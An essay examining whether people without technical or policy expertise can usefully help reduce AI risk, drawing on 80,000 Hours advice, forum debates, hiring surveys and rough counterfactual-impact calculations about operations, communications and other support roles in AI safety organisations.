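# Do people without technical or policy expertise have a valuable role in reducing AI risk?

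## The question and how 80,000 Hours answers it

AI risk is the danger that advanced artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of a whole civilisation. The best-known version is loss of control, in which people build systems that have goals of their own, the systems gain power, and nobody can stop them. People could also misuse AI. A small group could use it for surveillance and persuasion to seize power and keep it, or someone could use it to help design a pandemic. AI safety is the field that tries to make such outcomes less likely. It has an obvious place for researchers and engineers who study AI systems, and for policy specialists who work on the laws and agreements around them.

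Many of the people who urge others to join the field come from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and acts on them. Its best-known source of career advice is 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that grew out of a lecture Benjamin Todd and the philosopher William MacAskill gave in 2011. Todd recalls in 80,000 Hours' *Why read this guide?* that five of the 30 or so listeners decided to change their plans completely. The nonprofit is named after the number of hours in a typical career (40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years). It publishes guides and a podcast, runs a job board and gives free advice calls. It has ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016.

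That advice raises an awkward question for a reader who can neither train a neural network nor draft a regulation. Such readers are in quite different positions, and an argument that holds for one of them can fail for another, so it helps to separate three groups:

- **Experienced professionals from other fields**, such as a finance director or someone who has built up a startup's staff. They have a proven skill and usually know little about AI safety.
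- **Junior generalists**, who are early in their careers and want non-research work such as operations, programme management, recruiting or communications. They have enthusiasm and often some knowledge of the field, but a short record.
- **People who will keep their present job**, whether for money, family, location or temperament, or because they like it.

### The search for "Task Y"

The question is older than the present concern with AI. On an early episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, the host asked Nick Beckstead, then a grantmaker (someone who decides which projects a foundation or fund pays for), whether effective altruism (EA) should become a mass movement or stay closer to a research community. Beckstead leaned towards the research community because EA had no "scalable use" for large numbers of people. He thought it did not need 2,000 people working on AI strategy, for example. He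 contrasted EA with Teach for America, which trains large numbers of graduates to teach in American schools and has a clear role for everyone who joins. He thought EA's nearest equivalent was earning to give, which means taking or keeping a well-paid job to donate a large part of the income.

Alex Lawsen (2019), in *Can the EA community copy Teach for America?*, took that remark as a challenge. Lawsen had joined the British version of the scheme straight from university and had seen its commitment of only two years attract people who would otherwise never have considered teaching. EA offered nothing similar. Lawsen found it easy to convince people that they should do good effectively, but hard to answer when they asked what they could do to help. Lawsen proposed looking for a "Task Y" with some or all of these properties: people who cannot choose their career entirely on EA grounds can do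 it usefully; it is clearly effective, and stays so as more people take it up; and those who do it can see the good it does.

One commenter suggested donating as the obvious candidate, but Lawsen was unsure, because people can set up a standing order and forget it, which leaves little to keep them involved. Lawsen also worried that a small task might become a "stopping stone", so that people who would have gone on to do more settled for it. Other replies listed volunteer work, such as translating, editing and designing graphics, or doubted that a single Task Y existed, since the movement's needs were too varied. One commenter argued that a large pool of sympathetic people with operations experience would make it easier to close the "operations gap" at the time, and guessed that a shortage of managers would come next. Seven years later, 80,000 Hours reports a similar shortage.

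The second property, that the task should keep its value as more people take it up, is hard to meet. A job fails it almost by definition, because once one person fills the post, the next applicant has to look elsewhere. Lawsen's question therefore applies mostly to people who will keep their present job, and a list of vacancies does not answer it.

### The turn to AGI in 2025

80,000 Hours narrowed its work in 2025 to the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what humans can. Its reasons, given in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, were that AGI might arrive soon, that there was limited time to influence it before laws and norms settled, and that few people were working on the risks. The organisation would do little or no research into careers outside AI and would set a higher bar for including other causes on its job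 board. About 12 of its podcast's 38 main episodes in 2024 dealt with AI, and staff expected around 80% to do so over the following two years.

The announcement also said that 80,000 Hours did not think everyone trying to maximise the impact of their career should work on AI, and that personal situation and fit still mattered. Critics of the policy sometimes overlook this qualification. For readers better suited to other work, the announcement pointed to other organisations, including Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers, and said there was room for new ones.

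80,000 Hours' post on the Effective Altruism Forum drew a long thread of comments. Most of the objections concerned the narrowing of causes and the loss of an entry point for newcomers, rather than the role of non-technical people. One commenter, zdgroff, who worked on AI full-time, argued that central EA organisations should not commit entirely to one cause, and cited a survey in which about 30% of self-identified EAs said they would not have got involved if the movement had not focused on their top cause. An organiser of the University of Chicago group said that its introductory course ended by asking participants to sign up for an 80,000 Hours advice call, and that the group would probably stop doing this. Several people wanted a separate brand for the AI work. Nick Laing also objected to the tone and thought the announcement had left out the most serious downsides. A few commenters wanted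 80,000 Hours to take a stronger stance on AI. Geoffrey Miller, for example, saw no credible path to a safe AGI and wanted 80,000 Hours to campaign to shut down the race to build it.

Hardly anyone asked whether a person of ordinary skills could contribute. The closest comment was about temperament. Its writer expected to be decent at AI safety work but had decided against it because the subject would make them very anxious, and asked whether 80,000 Hours could recommend other paths for people like them. A staff member replied that the organisation had written nothing official about this, but that such concerns were one reason it did not recommend AI safety to everyone.

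The commenters were mostly people already inside the movement, and many were defending work on animals or global health, so their silence about skills doesn't show they agreed that everyone could find a place. But the narrower focus makes the question of skills more pressing. When 80,000 Hours covered many causes, a reader who did not suit AI work could move to another page of the same site. After 2025, that reader gets an older article or a referral. Staff conceded that the audience might shrink but hoped to gain new readers, including older people who respond more to urgency than to the earlier message. These older readers would mostly be experienced professionals.

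### Todd's case in 2026

Todd answered the question most fully in an interview for 80,000 Hours' podcast, recorded on 7 May 2026, shortly before a rewritten edition of the book *80,000 Hours* came out. The host, Zershaaneh Qureshi, asked what he would say to listeners who did not think they suited any AI-related role, or who could not change careers now.

Todd began with the breadth of AI risk, which people tend to equate with the technical problem of alignment, that is, getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Todd still ranks loss of control among the most important risks, but compares the whole AI transition to an Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. Concentration of power is a question of social science and geopolitics. Protecting against engineered pandemics mainly requires engineers and people who can build companies. If any AI systems are sentient, their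 moral and legal standing is a question for philosophers and lawyers.

This list is persuasive up to a point, but most of its items require some other kind of expertise. It should encourage a lawyer or an economist, but a recent graduate with good organising skills and no specialism learns only that the field is wider than it seemed.

Part of Todd's case concerns roles that generalists could fill. Organisations that 80,000 Hours surveyed often named operations work, such as management, HR, accounting, hiring and finding offices, among their biggest shortages. Todd added that anyone who had worked in business, or in nearly any other field, might have the skills. Communications was another large gap, from media work for organisations to individual writing. Todd said people could move into such roles within a couple of months, even with no background in AI. He recommended taking a crash course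 in the main risks and organisations, then talking to as many people in the field as possible, then applying for many jobs and fellowships with a piece of real work to show employers.

Todd acknowledged that many of these jobs are "very competitive", with many applicants for each place, and advised people who get no offers to spend a year or two learning a useful skill elsewhere, perhaps in a startup or in government. Complaints about the job market, including one from February 2026, are also based on this competition. So "a couple of months" describes what some people manage, and Todd gave no figure for how many try and fail. The one career the interview follows in detail took much longer. Jess Whittlestone studied philosophy, went into evidence-based policy at the Behavioural Insights Team, moved to AI ethics and policy, and came to lead the AI policy team at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience,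 a British think tank. Whittlestone acquired policy expertise along the way, so this career is not an example of working without it.

How much time people have to learn depends on when AGI arrives. Todd thinks someone with ten years in government might be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. He concludes that younger people should generally plan for somewhat slower scenarios, while established people can concentrate on the fast ones. Until January 2026, the 80,000 Hours strategy page referred to AGI by 2030. It now says "within the next decade" and treats arrival between 2030 and 2035 as more likely than arrival before 2030, though it does not give either period more than a 50% chance. A few more years would matter most to junior generalists, because they have the most left to learn.

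Todd had three suggestions for people who do not change jobs. They can donate to AI work, since money pays for someone else's labour. They can spread accurate ideas about AI, even by correcting misconceptions on social media. They can also help build political will, above all for a pause when AI systems begin to speed up their own development, because companies may not stop by themselves. Todd thought that people able to change careers would do more by changing than by donating.

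On its current site, 80,000 Hours gives much the same answer, with more conditions. Its homepage, *We'll help you find a role that shapes the future*, tells readers that they "don't need a technical background to make a big difference", and that the field also needs policymakers, managers, communicators and specialists. Because policymakers are on that list, this leaves open whether people without policy expertise have a valuable role. In the answers further down, the staff explain that they aim their advice mainly at people with the security to change paths, and that the careers they review most closely can be competitive and demanding. They point everyone else to donations, advocacy and political engagement.

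80,000 Hours' short article *AI safety needs more than engineers* is more encouraging. Its author, Avital, liked writing and talking to people, assumed that AI safety needed only technical talent and money, and went to study medieval history, but later found that organisations also have to hire, run events and raise funds. 80,000 Hours' more detailed career reviews are more encouraging for some people than for others. *Scaling organisations making AI go well* says that employers find senior posts the hardest to fill, and that even a candidate with an impressive CV will probably have to learn about AI safety first. *Building the field of AI safety* says that fieldbuilding, which means bringing people into AI safety, training them and connecting them with employers or funders, suits many kinds of skill but has "few obvious entry points".

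Todd's book, which 80,000 Hours also publishes online, covers non-technical paths in two places. The chapter on which jobs help most includes organisation-building and communicating ideas alongside research, policy and earning to give. An earlier chapter, for readers who stay where they are, gives three methods that differ slightly from those in the interview: donating, political advocacy, and being a "multiplier", someone who helps effective people do more. 80,000 Hours warns in *In which career can you make the biggest contribution?* that some people who set out to be multipliers generate less than one extra year of other people's effort for each year they put in, and so leave the cause worse off than if they had done the work themselves.

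### Counterfactual impact

That warning, like most of the disagreement about non-technical people, depends on counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened without them. The idea appears as a question in the show notes for Clearer Thinking's *How to use your career to help the world* (2026), a podcast episode with Devon Fritz: "If you vanished from your job tomorrow, what would change?"

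This can differ greatly from the value of the work itself. Suppose an AI safety organisation wants an events manager. Ana would do work worth 100 units a year, and the runner-up, Ben, would do work worth 90. If Ana takes the job, the organisation is better off by 10 than it would be with Ben. A full account also adds the value of what Ben does elsewhere and subtracts the good Ana was doing in her old job. If there were no Ben and the post would otherwise have stayed empty, Ana's events would be just as good, but her contribution to the organisation would be the whole 100. If she also needed so much supervision that a senior colleague lost work worth 120, her contribution would be minus 20.

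AI safety organisations plainly need accountants and recruiters, but the value of taking such a job depends on who would have done it otherwise, and how well. Todd observes that organisations lack operations staff and that the jobs draw many applicants. These observations seem to conflict, since a shortage suggests that Ana adds 100 and a crowd of applicants suggests that she adds 10. Both observations can be true if most applicants are not the kind of people employers lack. In that case, an experienced professional whom employers would trust with a senior post could add a great deal, while a junior generalist might add only slightly more than the next applicant would.

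People who keep their present job have the advantage of not displacing a runner-up, but their impact still depends on what would have happened without them. A donation adds less if a large foundation would have paid for the same project anyway. The effect of a letter to a legislator or a corrected misconception online is hard to measure, because nobody can observe the debate that would have taken place without it.

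## What operations, communications and other support staff contribute

### How a support job could reduce risk

Support work, such as booking venues or running payroll, can reduce AI risk only indirectly. Its value depends on what other people do with the time, money and colleagues that a good hire brings them. Researchers at an AI safety organisation may spend part of each week chasing invoices, arranging visas or reading job applications. A new operations manager takes over those tasks and sets up systems that make them less frequent. The researchers then do more research, and the director has more time to think about what they should be researching.

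If ten researchers each lose one day a week to administration, together they lose the equivalent of two full-time posts. A good operations hire who recovered 1.5 of those posts would raise the share of each researcher's week available for research from 80% to 95%. According to 80,000 Hours' *Operations management*, the operations team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley enables researchers there to spend over 95% of their working time on research.

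An eleventh researcher on the same salary, who would also lose a day a week, would have added only 0.8 of a post. But the advantage of hiring operations staff depends on the size of the team. With five researchers, the same proportional saving would be 0.75 of a post, slightly less than another researcher would add. In the team of ten, a second operations hire could recover at most the remaining half post. And if the runner-up for the first operations job would have recovered 1.2 posts, the person who takes it adds only 0.3 of a post.

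Saving time may be the smaller part of what support staff contribute. In a 2018 podcast episode with Tanya Singh, who worked in operations at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, 80,000 Hours listed other ways they can have an impact: making complex projects possible, letting an organisation grow faster, and preventing disasters that could bring it down. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of writing on the field's hiring needs, Zurek (2026) argues that one good head of operations might allow an organisation to hire several more researchers. If the post stays empty, the organisation may be unable to expand at all. Coefficient Giving (2025), a large funder of AI safety, similarly reported that its leaders' capacity had become an increasingly important constraint on its catastrophic risk teams as grants grew, and that hiring chiefs of staff had helped.

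Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who managed operations staff at the Future of Humanity Institute, cited a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico as an example of a project that depended on operations. He thought the conference had probably mattered more than any single piece of recent research. These judgements come from people who do operations work or hire for it, and nobody has measured how much the work reduced risk.

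### What each role involves

A chief operating officer (COO) helps the other leaders decide on strategy and then builds what their decisions require, such as a management structure, a pay policy or a hiring process. One expert told 80,000 Hours that the job resembles strategy consulting, except that the COO stays to carry out the advice. A top candidate might have led operations while an organisation grew from a handful of staff to 30, or from 30 to 100. The job also requires a lot of what employers call "context", meaning knowledge of AI safety, its organisations and their aims. For example, even a budget can depend on how fast the organisation expects AI to advance.

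A chief of staff works for one leader and does whatever frees that leader's time. Some answer the leader's email and sit in on most meetings, while others take over one area completely. One told 80,000 Hours about leading a hiring round and drafting public statements for a chief executive, who could then concentrate on more urgent strategic questions. A chief of staff has to know the field and how one particular person thinks, but the job doesn't always go to someone senior. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* (2026), an account of a training residency, includes two people working as chiefs of staff. Matt Handzel wrote job descriptions and approached candidates for a new organisation, and Eliana Du handled email and supported a search for a chief executive.

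A recruiting lead builds a network in the field, approaches promising people and manages hiring rounds. The recruiter needs considerable context to judge whether someone with a good CV understands what the organisation is trying to do. Some recruiters serve many employers at once. De Santis reports in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles* that the nonprofit's headhunting team ran 187 searches for 79 organisations in one quarter. An AI system drew up the first list from a database of over 16,000 candidates, and a human headhunter refined it. The service has helped place more than 40 people since 2025, though employers would presumably have found some of them anyway.

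Programme managers plan and run fellowships, workshops and conferences, from the first proposal to checking the results. One expert told 80,000 Hours that good programme managers were much harder to find than researchers, because fewer people wanted the job. They need to know enough about AI safety to decide whom a programme is for. Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton, for example, spent the residency preparing a three-day workshop for experienced professionals. They had to work out where in AI safety a lawyer or a former civil servant could be useful.

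Communications staff write for the public, deal with journalists and prepare launches. Two other residents, Dillon Nguyen and Vy Tran, helped the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publish *AI 2040: Plan A*. They proofread the text, looked for bugs on the website, built tools to track public reaction and helped with the launch event. A careful newcomer could do much of that, but would need more context to decide which media outlets to work with or to explain a disputed claim about AI to a reporter.

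Fundraising is often part of operations. At 80,000 Hours, the ten-person team that runs HR, finance and the office also does much of the fundraising. Fundraisers need enough context to explain the work to donors and write grant applications. Snyder-Beattie estimated that a typical project manager at the Future of Humanity Institute raised about $1 million a year from research councils and trusts, and argued that such a job could do more good than earning to give. Whether it does depends on where the money would otherwise have gone. A grant from a research council that rarely funds AI safety is new money for the field, but a grant from one of the field's regular funders may leave less for another AI safety organisation.

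### Hard ops and soft ops

Employers separate hard ops (specialist functions such as finance, law and HR) from soft ops (roles such as programme or talent management that need knowledge of the field). Zurek finds that organisations can typically hire for hard ops from outside the AI safety community but often have to hire for soft ops from inside it.

An accountant who can close the books at a hospital can close them at an AI safety nonprofit. 80,000 Hours points out that such work has clear steps and a standard job title, and that managers can easily tell whether it was done well. A programme manager may get a much vaguer instruction, such as to start a fellowship, and has to work out what would count as success. That depends on beliefs about AI that few outsiders hold. In an example from 80,000 Hours, a team that thinks humanity could go extinct within ten years will probably spend its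 money differently from an ordinary charity. Managers could explain this to a newcomer, but many feel too busy. In the experience of 80,000 Hours, staff who care less about the movement are also much more likely to leave, and the organisation then has to recruit and train replacements.

The distinction is less clear in small organisations, where the person who does the accounts may also plan the staff retreat and advise the director. Zurek's rule of thumb is that almost every operations job in a small organisation needs some familiarity with the field, while larger organisations have many jobs that don't. Specialists from outside the field may also find few openings. Of the 3,654 AI safety and security postings on the 80,000 Hours job board between March 2023 and March 2026, only 43 were tagged for finance skills and 44 for legal skills.

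### The operations gap since 2018

In *Why operations management is one of the biggest bottlenecks in effective altruism* (March 2018), Todd and Duda ranked operations among the movement's highest-impact roles. They relied largely on a 2017 survey of EA organisation leaders and on input from 12 people who had worked in operations. The survey only moderately supported their claim. When leaders named the skills their own organisations most needed, operations got 10 mentions, compared with 20 for generalist researchers and 15 for management.

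The same leaders estimated how much their recent hires were worth in donations. The median estimate was $1 million over three years for a senior hire and $250,000 for a junior hire. Leaders had to allow for the chance of hiring someone else, so the figures were meant to estimate counterfactual impact. But the survey grouped operations with research and outreach. The averages were also several times higher than the medians, because a few leaders gave very large figures.

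By 2020 the gap had narrowed. 80,000 Hours added a note to the article saying that more people had become interested in operations, partly because of the article itself. Organisations were finding it easier to hire from outside the movement, and the remaining openings had become more competitive. In early 2022, people on the EA Forum disagreed about whether the shortage had returned. Someone who worked on hiring at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) could easily think of more than ten organisations or projects that were struggling to find operations staff. A manager who had hired for fully remote organisations had never noticed a shortage, even in 2018, and suspected that the difficulty came from employers wanting staff in expensive cities. 80,000 Hours now says that funding growth in 2021 and 2022 increased the need again.

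So the shortage eased within about two years of the article, then returned for some employers when money arrived. People who train for today's shortage will probably find others doing the same.

### Evidence of a shortage in 2025 and 2026

In its 2026 career review, 80,000 Hours cites two surveys in which AI safety organisations said they struggled most to fill senior posts such as COO, chief of staff, director of operations and senior programme manager. The first appears to be the survey behind 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), for which Todd and a colleague asked 38 people who run leading organisations in the field whom they expected to hire, how applicants could prepare and which qualities were hardest to find. Great chiefs of staff were among the hardest people to find, as were people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens with AI context. 80,000 Hours did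 not publish how many leaders gave each answer. The review doesn't name the grantmaker behind the second survey or give that survey's sample size or questions.

Kairos (2026), a nonprofit that runs training programmes for the field, and the Berkeley research centre Constellation argued in April 2026 that the biggest talent gap had shifted from researchers to generalists. They counted over 20 research fellowships, which they expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year, and about seven fellowships for other roles, with around 300 places. They also drew on conversations with about 30 senior leaders.

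These counts are weaker evidence that training favours research than they seem, because the field also employs far more researchers than other staff. Kairos and Constellation themselves estimated a few thousand researchers and a few hundred people in other roles, which is roughly the same proportion. The job board is a better guide to demand. Of the 3,654 postings, 43% were tagged research and 19% operations (perhaps 15% without the strategy jobs that shared the tag until mid-2024). Research was therefore two or three times as common as operations in job adverts, but about seven or eight times as common as all other roles in training. The tags overlap, and employers fill many senior posts without advertising, but the difference is large enough to suggest that training leans towards research.

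Kairos and Constellation had a stake in the argument, because they used the same post to launch their own training programme for generalists, the Generator Residency. Kairos has since raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving to expand its programmes over two years. The residency brought 27 people to Berkeley for summer 2026. It aimed to get most of those who wanted a job into full-time work within 12 months of the programme's end. The organisers have published descriptions of the residents' projects but no placement figures, and the 12 months run until late summer 2027. Many of the projects bring more people into the field, including a shared directory of candidates and a weekend on AI safety for 40 leading competitive debaters. 80,000 Hours argues that one hour of good fieldbuilding can enable many hours of direct work, but that only happens if the people it attracts find something useful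 to do.

Other programmes have followed. MATS, a research fellowship, has added a track for founders and fieldbuilders, and *Concrete generalist projects in AI safety and how to do them* (2026) describes a new generalist category in SPAR, Kairos's programme of supervised projects. If these programmes grow, the shortage could ease again, as it did after 2018, at least at junior level.

Chris Clay (2025), in *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised*, had already argued that training favoured researchers. Clay counted over 20 full-time fellowships, only three of them for non-researchers, and cited a survey in which 25 EA leaders rated leadership, policy expertise and media engagement as the most valuable skills to recruit. Clay's main concern was that some non-research jobs go to people whom fellowships chose for their research ability. Those people tend to stay in the field, and some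 later become managers or advocates, relying on what is probably their second-best skill.

Clay imagined two applicants for a senior management post, a researcher who had become a research manager and an experienced manager from a technology company. Clay thought many employers would see the researcher as more committed to the cause. A hiring manager replied that they would also choose the researcher, but for a different reason. They had trained researchers to be adequate managers, but did not think they could teach the experienced manager enough about the technical work to set priorities well.

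The job board gives Clay some support. Of 349 postings for leadership roles, 52% were tagged for management and only 9% for research. But the tags cover only the main skills for each job, so they could easily miss the background knowledge that the hiring manager had in mind.

Another commenter suggested that there are so few training places in operations because employers hesitate to give interns work that can damage the whole organisation if done badly. Poor research, in the commenter's view, mostly wastes a mentor's time.

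### Whether outsiders can learn the field in weeks

Not every employer is short of support staff. In 2026 a group of generalists trying to enter the field conducted seven interviews with senior staff at AI safety organisations, two of them with the same person, and received one written reply. The leader of a small, established research organisation said that operations hiring was not among its main challenges, since a personal referral had solved its latest difficulty. Others said that the field had plenty of motivated juniors but lacked senior people who knew how businesses and governments work. So few accounts cannot show how common either view is. But the interviewers expected to find a general shortage of generalists, so these answers are unlikely to reflect their bias.

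Several participants thought that a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most generalist roles within weeks, while professional judgement takes years to develop. One organisation said that someone it hired to work with outside institutions, who had no AI safety experience, picked up the context in weeks and made the organisation much more efficient. Some of the leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey said that a fellowship or a course from the training organisation BlueDot could give talented people, or those with one to three years of relevant experience, enough context for jobs outside technical research. Joping Chai, who spoke at the panel event *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, joined Apollo Research as People & Operations Manager from outside the field, after working in consulting, online retail and Singapore's civil service.

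A former head of AI Safety Australia and New Zealand, a fieldbuilding group, doubted that newcomers could learn enough about the field in weeks without far more individual mentoring than anyone is likely to provide. The commenter argued that people in AI safety see the world in very different ways, and that a newcomer who has reduced those views to a few bullet points may wrongly believe they understand them. An accountant might never need that understanding, but someone in a broader role who can't follow the strategy will be hard to promote, and another organisation may later hire them for a job that doesn't suit them. Zurek, who had organised an EA community before moving into AI safety, could not imagine becoming a fieldbuilder from outside the community without something like the six-month full-time fellowship Zurek received.

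The two sides seem to have different jobs in mind. A finance director at a large organisation may need only a few weeks of reading, or none. A COO who has to stand in for the chief executive needs longer, and one expert told 80,000 Hours that they would accept a candidate with several fewer years of management experience if that person could do so.

Junior candidates also have a chance, despite the demand for senior staff. 80,000 Hours reports that many organisations have preferred to train and promote their early-career employees because they couldn't find experienced managers who share their outlook. Kairos now thinks the most promising people in its programmes start to have an impact within about five to nine months, rather than the one to three years it once expected, though in SPAR these may be only the top tenth of participants. A junior support job can therefore be worth more than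 the first year's work if the person hired is good enough to be promoted.

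## Why jobs stay open while hundreds of applicants are rejected

### The February 2026 exchange

Many people who apply for these jobs see no sign of a shortage. In *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, posted on the EA Forum, Nick (2026) asked why candidates with strong credentials struggled to find work if the field needed them. Every job on the 80,000 Hours board seemed to attract hundreds of applicants. Nick also asked why organisations didn't create more jobs, use more contractors, or pay a few senior people less and hire more researchers, if they had money and the problem was urgent. Nick added that if most people could only ever help indirectly, advisers should tell them so.

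Conor Barnes manages 80,000 Hours' job board and wrote up its survey of 38 leaders in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (2025). He replied that applicants with great credentials often lack the context or the particular skills a job requires. He added that a cause can need more people while its organisations have too few managers to take them on, because bringing new staff into a team and coordinating their work is very difficult. He also pointed out that many useful jobs are outside EA organisations.

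Nick was not satisfied. He argued that any employer with 300 good applicants will take the one who needs the least supervision, as employers do when workers are plentiful. By contrast, technology companies that were desperate for staff during the COVID pandemic hired people who didn't quite fit and trained them. If AI safety organisations can't coordinate more people, he said, they should spend money on middle managers and training.

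The comparison with technology companies is a little unfair. Another commenter noted that Google had just under 50,000 employees in 2013, and that a company that size can take risks on individual hires. In a team of ten, one bad hire is a tenth of the staff. Many technology companies also laid people off in 2022 and 2023, so their pandemic hiring is a doubtful model. But Nick's point about middle managers doesn't depend on the comparison. If a lack of managers holds organisations back, they have a strong reason to look for managers first.

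Other commenters thought the advertising was misleading. Ebenezer Dukakis imagined a restaurant that advertises its tacos all over the city and runs out after 50 customers. The people it turns away will not feel better on learning that the tacos really are delicious. Dukakis wanted the restaurant to keep advertising but tell people how many tacos it had. One reader, who had small children, a demanding job and no degree from a top college, wrote that they would want to know if recent elite graduates could fill every post.

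Todd does call many of the jobs "very competitive", but a reader can't tell from that warning whether the chance is one in five or one in 500.

Alex Parry blamed the employers. Parry argued that organisations say they need experienced managers but give so much weight to EA credentials that someone with two years in EA jobs can beat someone who has held far more responsibility elsewhere. In Parry's view, this leaves organisations short of capable managers and therefore afraid to grow. The evidence came from conversations with mid-career people who had used High Impact Professionals, a nonprofit that helps them move into such work, so it mostly reflects the applicants' side.

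### How many apply and how many are suitable

Applicant numbers vary widely. In *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, Ball (2025) described applying for about 25 jobs in several cause areas, and reported that most of the jobs had drawn 300 to 400 applicants and one more than 1,200. A staff member at 80,000 Hours replied that each of her five hiring rounds there had drawn between 91 and 137 applicants.

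The generalists who had interviewed senior staff earlier in 2026 went on to interview 18 experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety and seven people on the hiring side. One organisation told them it had received 670 applications for a single special projects post. A hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 candidates per round who looked ready for the next stage. Kairos and Constellation are much more pessimistic, reporting that many non-research posts attract hundreds of applicants but often only 0 to 5 who meet the core requirements.

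These figures differ partly because they describe different groups. Kairos and Constellation counted people with a strong commitment to the mission, real knowledge of AI safety and general competence. The hiring manager described people who looked good at first sight, some of whom do badly later. One organisation in the interviews found that candidates with impressive operations résumés did surprisingly poorly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled by setting priorities well, being thorough and showing independent judgement. A hiring round could easily begin with 20 promising résumés and end with two people the employer would hire. But both figures are impressions, and nobody has followed a large set of applicants from application to offer.

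Hundreds of applications are also weak evidence about AI safety in particular, because employers in other fields get them too. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry, quotes the head of a company that was hiring engineers and received about 1,000 applications a day, of which "maybe two" were relevant. At the same time, experienced engineers complained that employers ignored them. This mismatch arose in a market where employers don't select for EA credentials.

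Outsiders who apply only to advertised jobs may also be missing a large share of the market. *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles* includes a guess that employers fill 30% to 50% of paid jobs without a traditional open hiring round, for instance by asking for referrals.

### Too few suitable people, poor selection or too few managers

If most applicants could do the job, employers should rarely have to advertise it twice. The best figures on this are from animal advocacy. Commenting on Ball's post, someone from a careers organisation for that movement reported on about 3,000 jobs it had listed from 2021 to 2024. Employers had re-advertised 18% of the roughly 380 jobs it classed as high-impact, compared with 2.5% of the rest. This suggests that some jobs are hard to fill despite the many applicants. It does not show why, since an employer with unreasonable standards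 would re-advertise just as often as one with no suitable applicants.

The 25 interviews contain several signs of poor selection. One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with leaders and a work trial. Another candidate completed weeks of tests, then met a final interviewer who was unfamiliar with their earlier submissions. One employer tested one skill for a job that mainly needed another. Most of the career changers joined the study after reading the group's first article, so frustrated people may be overrepresented. The testimony from the hiring side is harder to dismiss. Five interviewees on that side described screening questions, such as which events a candidate had attended, that rewarded familiarity with the community over professional competence. Three organisations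 had trouble interpreting credentials from outside the community.

So Parry is probably right that some employers overlook good people. It's unclear how many, because the same questions may also test for context that a broad role actually requires.

A shortage of managers can explain why organisations create so few junior posts. It can't explain why an advertised post stays open for months, unless it is itself a manager's post, because an employer who advertises has normally decided that somebody can manage the new hire. *Is there a structural mismatch between EA-aligned talent and opportunities?*, a forum thread from January 2026, includes the argument that many capable people fail because employers have so few places. This is plausible for junior generalists, since when 670 people apply for one job, 669 will be rejected however good they are. Senior posts seem to stay open because few people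 have both the experience and the context, and employers struggle to recognise some of those who do.

### What one more applicant adds

Crowding affects how much difference the person hired makes. The operations manager in the earlier example recovers 1.5 posts' worth of researchers' time. That manager adds only 0.1 of a post if the runner-up would have recovered 1.4, but the full 1.5 if the job would otherwise have stayed empty.

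Some employers have estimated in dollars how much more their first choice is worth to them than their second. A commenter under *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* cited a 2024 survey of EA leaders in which the median estimate was $50,000 for junior staff and $225,000 for senior staff. Another commenter took the survey to mean that this difference was about a third of the hire's whole value. If so, the runner-up in the operations example would recover 1.0 post and the person hired would add 0.5.

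That commenter thought a third was far too high, especially for junior jobs. It would mean that an employer should be about equally happy with the first choice working two-thirds of the week on full pay and the second choice working all of it. Employers have also seen their first choice at work but not the runner-up, and the same hiring round with different tasks might have produced a different winner. Ball added that only seven people had answered. Figures like these deserve little weight, but a third does seem too high. In a large pool of similar juniors, the gap is probably closer to 0.1 than to 0.5.

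Applicants spend time on hiring rounds too. If each of the 670 people spent two hours on the special projects application, together they spent 1,340 hours, or two-thirds of a 2,000-hour working year. Two hours is low for people who get beyond the first form. *Applying to EA orgs?* (Farestvedt and Williamson, 2025) describes a recruiter who spent more than 100 hours on a search that covered 16 EA organisations, or over six hours for each. But two hours is far too high for applications that an AI system wrote in a minute. If nine in ten were written that way, the other 67 people spent 134 hours in total, at two hours each.

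If the best applicant's advantage over the runner-up is 0.1 of a post, choosing the best applicant gains 200 hours a year. If everyone's hours are equally valuable, that gain takes almost seven years to make up for 1,340 hours of applications, but only eight months to make up for 134. Filling a post that would otherwise have stayed empty gains 3,000 hours a year, which makes up for 1,340 hours in under six months.

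Employers spend only a small share of this time. Initial screening reportedly takes them between 30 seconds and about five minutes per candidate, so 670 applications would take about six to 56 hours. One commenter guessed that even a slightly poor hire could take up more than 60 hours of colleagues' time a year. A large hiring round can therefore make sense for the employer even when it wastes a great deal of other people's time.

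Anaeli V., a commenter on Nick's post, argued that if only a tenth as many people applied, the best of them would be about as good. Another commenter liked the idea of closing applications after the first 70 or so. A rough calculation gives them some support. If applicants' ability is normally distributed, the best of 670 will on average be about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 67 about 2.4. But employers can't observe ability directly, and as Zurek notes in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, even the best assessment methods correlate only moderately with job performance. With a correlation of 0.5, the top scorer among 670 would be about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean in real ability, and the top scorer among 67 about 1.2.

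That loss is noticeable but modest. The cap does more damage if most applications are junk, because the first 67 might then include only seven serious candidates. A cap also favours people who hear about the job early, often insiders.

### Why juniors wait for supervisors

The shortage of supervisors is best documented among researchers. MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at the end of 2025. Fellowships were producing many talented juniors, but each senior researcher could mentor only a few before the quality of the work suffered. Funding could cover juniors' salaries but could not supply people to supervise them. Employers therefore looked for people who could work independently from the start.

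Suppose a field has 100 senior researchers, each of whom can supervise four juniors at a time, and each junior needs two years of supervision. The field's organisations can then take on about 200 new juniors a year. If fellowships train 400 a year, half of them will be rejected, and training 800 would only mean more rejections. The rejected juniors also miss the supervised work that would have made them independent, so the field has fewer supervisors later.

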